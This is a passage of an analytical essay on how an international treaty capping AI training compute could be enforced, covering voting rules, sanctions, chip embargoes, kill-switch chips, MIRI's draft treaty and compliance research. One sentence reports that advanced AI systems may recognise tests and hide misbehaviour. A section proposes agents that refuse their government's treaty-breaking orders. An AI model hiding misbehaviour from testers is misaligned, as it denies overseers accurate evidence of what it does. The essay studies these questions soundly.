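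As few as six votes could be enough to find the United States in breach, the same number that could be enough to change the training limit, although Article III lets the accused state vote on its own case. The United States could also prevent a finding by persuading five other members to stay away with it, because the remaining nine would fall short of the quorum of ten. The IAEA's two-thirds quorum has the same weakness, but twelve members in total would have to stay away.

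The draft treaty's definitions make the Council's task easier. Any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, so a government could not defend a huge training run by claiming it was for medical research. The IAEA has found questions of purpose much harder to settle. It agreed a plan with Iran in 2007 to clear up outstanding questions about the country's nuclear programme, but did not issue its final assessment until December 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

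In MIRI's later agreement, the consensus rule would let the United States and China each block a finding, whether against itself or a friendly country, while Brazil could not block any.

The usual remedy for this is to take away the accused's vote. That does not work on a council of two, because if the United States accused China and China could not vote, the United States alone would decide. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because the agreement can respond faster if fewer governments have to approve changes. That is a good reason to let a small council set the training cap, but it does not justify letting the same council judge breaches.

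The council can grow. If it had five members, three would be neither accuser nor accused, although the two superpowers would put all three under enormous pressure. Alternatively, the drafters could borrow the WTO's rule, so that findings by the Coalition Technical Body, which oversees verification, would stand unless the United States and China both rejected them. Neither government could then block a finding alone. Either could still try to control who worked for the technical body, so appointments would need the same protection.

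### Experts, or each state for itself?

The superpowers have usually judged for themselves whether the other has broken a treaty. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles set up a commission where they could discuss complaints, but nobody could rule on them. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the two governments argued until the United States left the treaty in August 2019. America's NATO allies accepted its account, but no neutral body examined the evidence.

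There is a serious case for letting each state judge violations for itself. A government that believes a rival is about to build a catastrophically dangerous system will not wait for a tribunal, whatever it has signed. It may also have intelligence that it refuses to show to foreign experts. MIRI's agreement partly allows for this by supporting separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance to their own satisfaction. A treaty with no central judge would also at least avoid the risk of that judge being paralysed.

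But self-judgment works badly for everyone else. The Netherlands and Japan would have to decide whether to join a boycott of China without an independent finding, and they have good reason to want one because American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 were wrong.

Finke writes that governments might resist an expert council that decided when AI had become safe enough to relax the limits, because they might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. These are good objections to letting experts decide how much risk to accept. They apply much less to a panel that determines whether a company used more than 10^24 FLOP, because the answer does not depend on anyone's values. Lawyers would still have to decide what counts under the treaty.

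An expert panel can also be shut down if a single state is able to block the renewal of its mandate. In 2015 the Security Council created a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and within weeks Russia had vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention replaced the team in June 2018 by letting the convention's own organization, the OPCW, identify attackers. The decision passed 82 to 24, in a vote that no single state could block. The OPCW's investigators first blamed the Syrian air force in April 2020, for attacks that had taken place three years earlier.

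The case for an independent panel is stronger, as long as its job is to establish facts and apply the treaty's definitions. The panel should have a permanent mandate and members with fixed terms, and its findings should stand unless a large majority of the parties rejects them. The United States and China would probably insist on keeping the right to act on their own judgment in an emergency, and drafters could concede this without giving up the panel. A government that acted before the panel reported would have to explain itself to experts who had seen the inspectors' data, and other countries could wait for the panel's findings before choosing a side.

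## What can be done to a state that breaks the treaty

Suppose an independent panel finds that the United States broke the treaty by letting a company train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The other parties can suspend the treaty, suspend other obligations, go to the Security Council or, in a few cases, use force. Unlike a national regulator, they have no officers they can send to seize the chips.

Other states can also respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly steps that break no rule, such as recalling an ambassador or refusing to sell goods that no treaty obliges them to sell. Retorsion matters more than usual for AI because few countries have promised to sell advanced chips to anyone. World trade rules restrict export bans, but they make an exception for national security.

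### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets states respond to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the other can suspend or end it. If it has more, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a breach of a disarmament treaty might.

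A breach of a training cap would probably have that effect. But if China responded by suspending the cap and training its own large model, there would be two forbidden training runs instead of one. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) gives the example of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, where it would make no sense to answer the killing of one rare animal by killing another.

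The threat of suspension could still deter a government that wanted to get ahead, since its rivals would be free to catch up. But suspending the treaty would also let the race resume, which is a poor remedy if the race itself is the danger. It would be safer to suspend only part of the treaty, for example by keeping the cap but withholding chips or research that the violator would otherwise receive. For this to work, the treaty must give its members benefits they would not want to lose.

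Suspension can also be slow. Article 65 normally requires three months' notice, although it makes an exception for special urgency.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure goes further because it allows a state to suspend obligations under a different agreement. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for countermeasures in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Courts and governments often cite the Articles as a statement of existing law, although the Articles are not a treaty.

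In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its flights to Paris. The United States thought this broke an aviation agreement and ordered Air France to stop some of its flights to Los Angeles. The two governments went to arbitration before the order took effect, and the arbitrators accepted the American response because it was not clearly disproportionate. China could likewise threaten to stop some American airlines' flights after a forbidden training run in the United States.

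The injured state must first call on the violator to comply and must itself offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights. Its measures should be reversible as far as possible, and they must be proportionate. In the 1997 case about the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting most of the river after Hungary stopped work.

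It is unclear what response would be proportionate to a training run that has not yet hurt anyone. A government that believed the run endangered human survival could claim the right to take severe measures, which another government would call outrageous if it saw the run as a technical lapse.

States may use countermeasures to press a violator to comply or make amends, but not to punish it. This limit is a problem because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in about nine hours, before other states could act to stop it. Drafters could define keeping the resulting model as a continuing breach. Other states could then lawfully maintain pressure until the violator deleted the model, although nobody could be sure that every copy was gone.

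A secret training run has no obvious victim who could act against the state responsible, but the Articles on State Responsibility largely solve this problem. If a breach radically changes the position of every other party, Article 42 treats them all as injured. If the United States committed such a breach, Brazil and Japan could both act against it.

The law is less settled for states that the breach has not injured. Hathaway and Shapiro wrote that such states may not take countermeasures, but Article 54 leaves the question open. Since 2022 Western governments have frozen roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, although Russia had not attacked any of them.

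### The Security Council and the veto

States may choose to take countermeasures, but the Security Council can oblige every UN member, including those outside the AI treaty, to take part in sanctions. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order an embargo or authorise force, and its orders override members' other treaty obligations.

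In 1992 the Council imposed flight and arms sanctions on Libya to make it hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya handed them over in 1999. The Council was more hesitant with South Africa. In 1963 it asked members to stop selling arms to the apartheid government, with Britain and France abstaining, and it didn't make the embargo mandatory until 1977. Hathaway and Shapiro think mandatory sanctions generally work better but need more political agreement.

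A UN Security Council decision to impose sanctions or authorize force takes nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. A Council member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore each veto sanctions against themselves or their allies, as could Britain, France and Russia.

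In 1950 the UN Security Council was able to support the defence of South Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. Later that year, the General Assembly claimed the power to recommend collective action when a veto blocks the Council, but it can't order states to act.

The UN Security Council would be useful mainly when the United States and China agreed to act against a third country. They might be strong enough to stop that country anyway, but a resolution would oblige its other trading partners to join in.

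### When force is lawful

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The two accepted exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs".

A training run is not an armed attack, but many governments accept that a state may also defend itself against an armed attack that is about to happen. They often cite the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote about British forces' destruction of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. He said the need for self-defence must leave "no moment for deliberation".

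A training run due to finish within hours might be urgent enough to meet that requirement for self-defence. It would still be hard to identify an attacker or a target, because the company would not intend to attack anyone. Lawyers would have to stretch the law of self-defence to cover an accident that had not yet happened.

In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions. A state that bombed a data centre might likewise break the law and face little punishment.

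### Outcasting

For most breaches, the lawful responses are economic and diplomatic, and other states have to carry them out. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that this is still law enforcement, and that people who demand a world police force are treating the modern state as the only model of law.

In that model, each rule is backed by another. A driver must not park in front of a fire hydrant. If she does, she must pay a fine, and if she doesn't pay, officials can impound her car. The rules count as law only if the system's own officials may use physical force somewhere along this chain.

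Hathaway and Shapiro accept, for the sake of argument, that law must be enforced, but they deny that the enforcers must belong to the legal system or use violence. Medieval Iceland had courts and an assembly but no police, and private people acted against anyone a court had outlawed. The medieval Church excommunicated offenders, and other Christians were supposed to avoid them.

Outcasting is a nonviolent way to enforce a treaty by denying a violator the benefits of cooperation. Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), a blog summary of the article that uses the term, stresses that it is much more than shaming or shunning. Kelsen likewise distinguished shunning by neighbours from a legal sanction.

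The Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty can punish violators even when nobody can withhold its main benefit. The ozone layer protects even countries that break the Protocol. The negotiators therefore added a benefit that can be withheld, by letting members trade the controlled gases with one another but not with outsiders. If a member breaks the rules, the parties can suspend its trading rights, and the other members must then stop trading those gases with it. The limits on Russian exports in the 1990s were a mild version of this penalty.

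Hathaway and Shapiro classify such arrangements by five features:

| Arrangement | Must members take part? | Does a treaty body decide first? | Do they withhold the same kind of benefit? | Must the response be proportionate? | Do uninjured states join in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| World Trade Organization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| International Coffee Agreement | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
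| CITES | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first row simplifies the law, since the International Law Commission's commentary does not limit countermeasures to the same kind of obligation.

States that weren't harmed by a violation rarely help punish it without a prior ruling, because false accusations could destroy the cooperation that the treaty is meant to protect. CITES, which regulates trade in endangered species, can work without a ruling because a customs officer only has to check whether an animal or plant has the right papers. The same approach could work for unlicensed chip shipments. A secret training run is much harder to prove, so states should wait for an independent finding before imposing an embargo in response to one.

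### Shutting a state out of the chip supply

Chips look well suited to outcasting. Few countries can do without imports from TSMC, ASML and the three main makers of fast memory, and a country that lost access could not quietly replace these suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that factories for frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

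Even so, only three of the eight proposals they compare include export controls on AI chips, and only two include controls on chipmaking equipment. MIRI's agreement has both.

An embargo stops a country from getting more chips, but the country can keep using the ones it has. With 10,000 H100s, it could complete about 300 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, but a single run of 10^27 FLOP would take about three years. An embargo can therefore help keep a country below a high cap, but under MIRI's low cap it would come far too late unless inspectors also secured the existing chips.

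Hathaway and Shapiro admit that outcasting favours powerful states. Antigua won a case at the World Trade Organization over American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. The amount was a small fraction of what Antigua had asked for, 58% of its imports came from the United States, and it relied on the United States for its security.

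Taiwan would find it hard to punish the United States, because it depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. The Netherlands would find it hard too, because ASML develops and builds part of its most advanced machines in California. Both could help exclude Brazil without much harm to themselves.

China is also a harder case than Brazil because American export restrictions, in place since October 2022, have already cut off much of its supply of advanced AI chips. Hathaway and Shapiro note that sanctions could take little more from Burma because it was already isolated. China has responded to the restrictions by building up its own industry. A treaty could restore some of the supply in exchange for inspections, on the condition that it would be cut off again after a breach. American officials who see the export controls as a way to stay ahead would probably resist this.

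The two superpowers can still hurt each other. China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced much stricter export controls on them, then suspended the controls within weeks as part of a truce in which the United States also suspended a new export rule. Although this was a trade dispute rather than law enforcement, it suggests that neither country is immune to exclusion.

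### The exchange of April 2026

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that economic pressure would have to be backed by force. He wrote the post after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and much of it explains why violence by individuals could not stop AI.

Yudkowsky begins with a joke about tax. If you don't pay, the state fines you, then jails you for not paying the fine, then shoots you if you try to escape. Hathaway and Shapiro describe the same kind of chain. Yudkowsky accepts that law rests on force, but he thinks people in a well-run state can predict and avoid that force because it comes from a short list of sources whose rules anyone can learn.

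He argues that a ban on superintelligence would need such force everywhere, because a data centre in Iceland could be as deadly as one in California. Closing one company would leave its competitors free to buy the chips. He would gather the world's AI chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, the United States and China should warn it that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons. If diplomacy failed, they should carry out the strike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

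Yudkowsky wants such warnings to be blunt, because wars have started when a leader misread a threat. He suggests that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's diplomatic language as a sign of weakness. A commenter replied that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, who wrongly told him the British were bluffing. If so, blunter language might not have helped.

A reply on the forum LessWrong agreed about individual violence but called international law "largely a fiction", especially when interests diverge sharply. Its main example was the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia later invaded, and no other country sent its army to stop it.

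The reply also argued that nuclear war looked like a loss for both sides, whereas a government may think that the first country to build superintelligence will win outright. It argued that governments that tend to back down probably would not bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

The Budapest Memorandum is weaker evidence than it looks, because its signatories did not promise to defend Ukraine. They promised to consult one another, and to go to the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. Commenters added that Ukraine had received a great deal of military aid, and that Russia's nuclear weapons kept other countries from doing more. The second point supports the sceptic, because China's nuclear weapons could also deter other countries from acting against it if it broke a treaty.

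The commenters' best answer was that most officials see AI as a source of military advantage, but might accept sacrifices they now refuse if they came to see it as a possible successor to humanity. This seems right, but no enforcement clause can change their minds in that way. Another commenter thought the main obstacle was a small group of people in the United States who are already ahead in AI and want to stay ahead.

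One commenter pointed out that many national laws also go unenforced, yet nobody concludes that the legal system is a fiction. Kelsen would agree that a few spectacular violations don't show that a legal order is ineffective on the whole.

The sceptic sounds more like Austin. But Austin only denied that treaties are law, which doesn't show that one would fail.

The airstrike Yudkowsky proposes is close to Kelsen's idea of a sanction, because a rule would provide for it in advance. Austin would call the threat to North Korea a command but not positive law.

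The plan lacks what Hart calls a rule of adjudication. Governments can predict when force will be used only if they know who decides that a data centre is illegal, and how. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a related objection, that states can themselves be capricious.

Hart's warning about punishing the strongest states applies here too. Yudkowsky uses North Korea as his example because the United States and China could act against it together, but an American strike on a data centre in China could start a nuclear war.

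### MIRI's protective actions and the Charter

If Anyone Builds It proposes treaty clauses for this kind of force. Under Article XI of its draft treaty, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions.

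Article XII also lets any party take protective actions on its own judgment if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions can include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

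A state that acts against a violator must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The other parties agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

These safeguards are sensible, but the draft undermines them by presuming that a run over the cap is an attempt to build superintelligence. Someone with 1,000 H100s could exceed the cap in about two weeks, and the presumption could then justify an attack. The requirement of proportionality might still protect that person, but it would be safer to reserve military force for much larger runs.

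The draft bases protective actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that this may require pre-emptive action. A treaty can't authorise pre-emptive action that the Charter prohibits, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. Nor can the parties waive the rights of countries that never joined. Unless the Security Council authorised it, a strike on a non-party's data centre would be lawful only if the general law of self-defence allowed it, which is doubtful.

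The drafters could have each party consent in advance to military intervention if it breaks the treaty. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. But lawyers disagree about whether advance consent still counts if the government objects when the troops arrive.

Such clauses can also be abused. The 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's independence gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and Turkish troops are still there. The AI draft forbids permanent occupation, but it leaves the first decision to the state that wants to attack.

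If Anyone Builds It supports the article with precedents, including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These precedents show that states sometimes take such actions, but not that the Charter permits them.

### Chips that several states must unlock

A technical lock could avoid some of these problems by making forbidden training impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. Jointly licensed chips and mutual shutdown switches, which *If Anyone Builds It* mentions as barriers to withdrawal, could do this.

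Ansari describes how a licensed chip could work. Thousands of small security circuits, which take up less than 1% of the chip's area, each control an essential part of it. Each circuit has an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. To renew it, the owner needs a digitally signed licence, which the circuit checks. If no licence arrives, the circuits disable the chip. In the joint version, all or a majority of a group of governments would have to sign the licence.

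If both superpowers had to sign, either could stop the other's chips by withholding its signature. This veto would work against a violator, whereas a Security Council veto protects one. But either government could also use it in an unrelated dispute to shut down the other's hospitals and banks, if these depended on the chips. A majority rule among five governments would reduce this danger, but the United States or China could then be outvoted.

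Parts of this technology already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip has secret keys built in at the factory and checks that its basic software is genuine, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But a single company controls each of these systems. Ansari found no prototype that requires approval from several parties and rates the idea speculative. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what should happen if a government doesn't reply.

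A treaty that relied on kill switches would be politically difficult, because China would have to accept them openly in imported chips and put them in its own. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips verify their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

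Each government would need engineers who could inspect the designs, watch production and take apart a random sample of finished chips. Publishing the design of the security circuits would help, because outside experts could then look for flaws. But the millions of AI chips already in use have no joint lock, so inspectors would still have to find and monitor them.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

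Another proposal, from the Institute for Law & AI article *Treaty-Following AI*, would build restraint into AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey the government that deployed it unless an instruction would violate a particular treaty. Governments could then make credible promises about what their agents would do, perhaps with less intrusive monitoring.

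If a defence ministry told such an agent to set up a training run above the cap, the agent would refuse. That refusal could matter a great deal if AI systems came to do most AI research, because a secret project would then have few human employees who could object or report it.

The agent would keep applying the treaty until someone retrained or replaced it, whereas the British customs officer would stop enforcing the chemical weapons ban if Parliament repealed the Act that implements it.

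The closest existing examples are the written principles that companies use to shape their models' behaviour. The article also mentions Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI has marketed as trained on material including the laws of war. Neither shows that an agent would follow a treaty if its own government wanted it to cheat.

The agent would also have to interpret the treaty. If the text did not say whether post-training counted towards the cap, American and Chinese agents might disagree. The article suggests that agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or that a treaty could set special rules and appoint arbitrators. It also favours treating an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, so a government could not blame a breach on its software.

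Checking the agents would be at least as hard as checking the chips. Inspectors could test an agent before certifying it, but Yudkowsky notes that the latest AI systems usually recognise when someone is testing them and may hide misbehaviour. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the government was using the certified agent, not an altered copy. According to Ansari, secure hardware could eventually prove what software a chip is running without revealing secrets, but it is not yet ready to do this across a large data centre.

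Even a perfectly obedient agent would constrain only the government that used it. A government that wanted to break the treaty could use another agent or human engineers instead, and inspectors would again have to look for the chips.

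## Whether states keep treaties that no central authority enforces

Governments keep many treaties that nobody could force them to keep. Their reasons matter for a cap on training runs, because the lawful responses to a breach are slow and work worst against the strongest countries. If governments mostly comply out of habit and a sense of duty, weak responses may be enough. But a cap that denied the United States and China something they badly want would be much harder to sustain if governments comply because most treaties require little of them.

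The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. Lawyers often repeat this claim, but Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, could find no evidence offered for it. It isn't clear how to count compliance. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan for decades but also invaded Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite claim, that states break their promises whenever it suits them, is equally impossible to test.

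### Breaches as problems to manage

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, both former senior US officials, assume that states tend to comply with treaties. A treaty usually serves its members' interests at least partly, because they negotiated it. Once it is in force, officials follow it as they follow other rules, since weighing the pros and cons each time would take too much work. An official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade many colleagues. Chayes and Chayes also argue that governments would not spend years negotiating the wording of treaties unless they expected it to constrain them.

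In their view, few breaches are deliberate, and many come from ambiguity. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned tests of its "components". A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against detailed internal rules and concluded that none involved a component. The rules were secret, so Soviet lawyers could not check them. Governments could disagree just as sincerely over whether post-training counts towards a cap.

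Some governments fail to comply with treaties because they lack the staff or money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported how much CFC gas they consumed, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Some breaches are also temporary, because industries take years to change.

If these are the main causes, clarifying the rules and helping governments follow them makes more sense than punishing them. Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and may not work. Political scientists call this view the managerial school. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes its members as arguing that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

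Chayes and Chayes don't expect perfect compliance with treaties. For comparison, drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly leave them alone. Treaties can also survive serious breaches. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The United States complained for years and linked the issue to future agreements, but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

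This account is persuasive about paperwork and pollution, but it does not fit every environmental treaty. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is clearly written and gave its parties enough time to comply, yet some missed their targets, and parties with more capable governments did no better than the rest.

Chayes and Chayes's argument is less reassuring about AI. They expect security treaties to need stricter compliance because the stakes are so high, and they accept that one flagrant violation by a major power might cause a treaty to collapse.

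### What a high compliance rate can hide

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply with treaties. They argue that this does not make enforcement unimportant, since states choose which treaties to sign.

They imagine a school board member who wants to save money on music. Her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds similarly few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, so she can't know without accounting for the difficulty of the music.

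Governments may keep most treaties because they avoid signing ones they would want to break. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be very deep for the United States and China, whose companies have already exceeded it, but would require almost no change from most other countries. If 190 states joined and only those two broke the cap, the treaty would have failed despite a 99% compliance rate.

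Deeper treaties need stronger punishments. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better for a while if it cheats. In simplified form, suppose cheating brings a one-off gain *g*. The other country then goes back to high tariffs for *n* periods, and in each of them the cheater loses the treaty's benefit, *b*. The treaty holds if

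*g* ≤ *b*(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where δ is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95. As the treaty gets deeper, *g* grows faster than *b*, so the punishment has to last longer. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a tariff cut of 5%. Even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

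The model assumes that there will be later periods when a cheater can be punished. A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to win for good may think there will be no such periods. The right-hand side is then close to zero, and no threat of later retaliation would deter it. But if that government believed superintelligence would kill everyone, *g* would be negative and it would want to comply anyway. How much enforcement an AI treaty needs depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI.

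Downs and colleagues think that, for treaties in general, changes in ideas, technology and prices have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they argue that nobody knows how to bring about such changes on purpose, whereas governments do know something about punishment.

### Evidence on both sides

Arms control mostly supports the view of Downs and colleagues that states avoid deep commitments. The 1979 SALT II agreement, for example, let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The main exceptions are the treaties from the end of the Cold War, which required large cuts but had little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues give these treaties less weight because the Soviet system soon disappeared. That reason is less convincing for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two countries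 signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

Their evidence that some breaches are deliberate is stronger. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than they had announced. Confusion about the rules or a lack of skilled officials is unlikely to explain that.

Both sides cite the case of oil tankers. From 1954 a series of agreements limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains often ignored the limits because nobody was watching. In 1978 governments switched to regulating equipment, requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water so that it never mixed with oil. Chayes and Chayes report that compliance with this rule was close to 100%, and present it as a success for better design. Downs and colleagues reply that a tanker without the right certificate could be detained in port, costing its operator about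 $20,000 a day.

Both explanations seem right. Port officials could detain ships effectively because they could see when a ship was missing a tank, but they could not see oil being discharged at night in mid-ocean. For AI, a rule about how data centres are built, such as a requirement for slow network cables, would likewise be easier to check than a rule about what the chips compute.

### What 224 studies found

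Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, looked for an answer in statistics. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to the project leader's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine in one analysis, which covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

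In the study, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant benefit. A few seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, was associated with more child labour.

They also compared four design features. Outside trade and finance, procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, but treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without such mechanisms.

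This is awkward for the managerial school, which relies on transparency. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong.

Governments choose which treaties include penalties, and they may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Those treaties would do better even without penalties. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the comparison of enforcement mechanisms in advance. This makes it less likely that the researchers picked out a chance result, but it doesn't remove the selection problem.

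To combine such different studies, the researchers also converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A small effect in a huge dataset can have a high Z-statistic, so the statistic reflects how clearly a study detected an effect more than how large the effect was. Security treaties are especially hard to measure because their main benefit may be a war that never happened.

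The review's most important limitation for AI is that it left out treaties between two countries. Those include nearly all nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and Russia, the closest precedent for a bargain between the United States and China.

The finding on trade may mean that states can do without a central enforcer when each of them can retaliate. A country that breaks a trade deal can expect its partners to raise their own tariffs, even if the treaty doesn't mention penalties. Downs and colleagues suspected that this kind of decentralised enforcement was the most effective.

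Treaties negotiated among fewer than about five countries seemed to achieve more than those with hundreds of parties, which slightly favours starting an AI treaty with the United States and China. Treaties' effects also looked larger when researchers measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

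### CFC-11: a breach that anyone could measure

Averages across 53 treaties can't show why a particular treaty held or failed. Three cases with very different outcomes are more useful for that.

Foam manufacturers used to make insulation with CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required all members to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but the leaks should shrink each year. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that global emissions had instead risen by about 25% since 2012.

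Their instruments were too far away to identify a country. A second team used measuring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sometimes lie downwind of China. In 2019 it reported that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

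The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted producers, although no other state imposed sanctions. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level.

This case is good evidence for the managerial school. The Chinese government had itself banned CFC-11 and had little reason to protect small foam manufacturers, so evidence and embarrassment were enough to make it act. But the companies stopped because the government chose to use its police and courts, not because someone explained the rules to them.

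Scientists also took more than five years to notice and report the rise. The ozone layer could tolerate this delay because the damage builds up slowly and depends on the total amount of gas. The illegal emissions have probably set back the layer's recovery by a few years at most.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

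The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Around the time it joined the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to develop civilian medicines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

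In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an account that several respected American scientists found believable. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

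American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they did not want to endanger his reforms. Soviet officials let foreign experts visit some sites in 1991 but obstructed them. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

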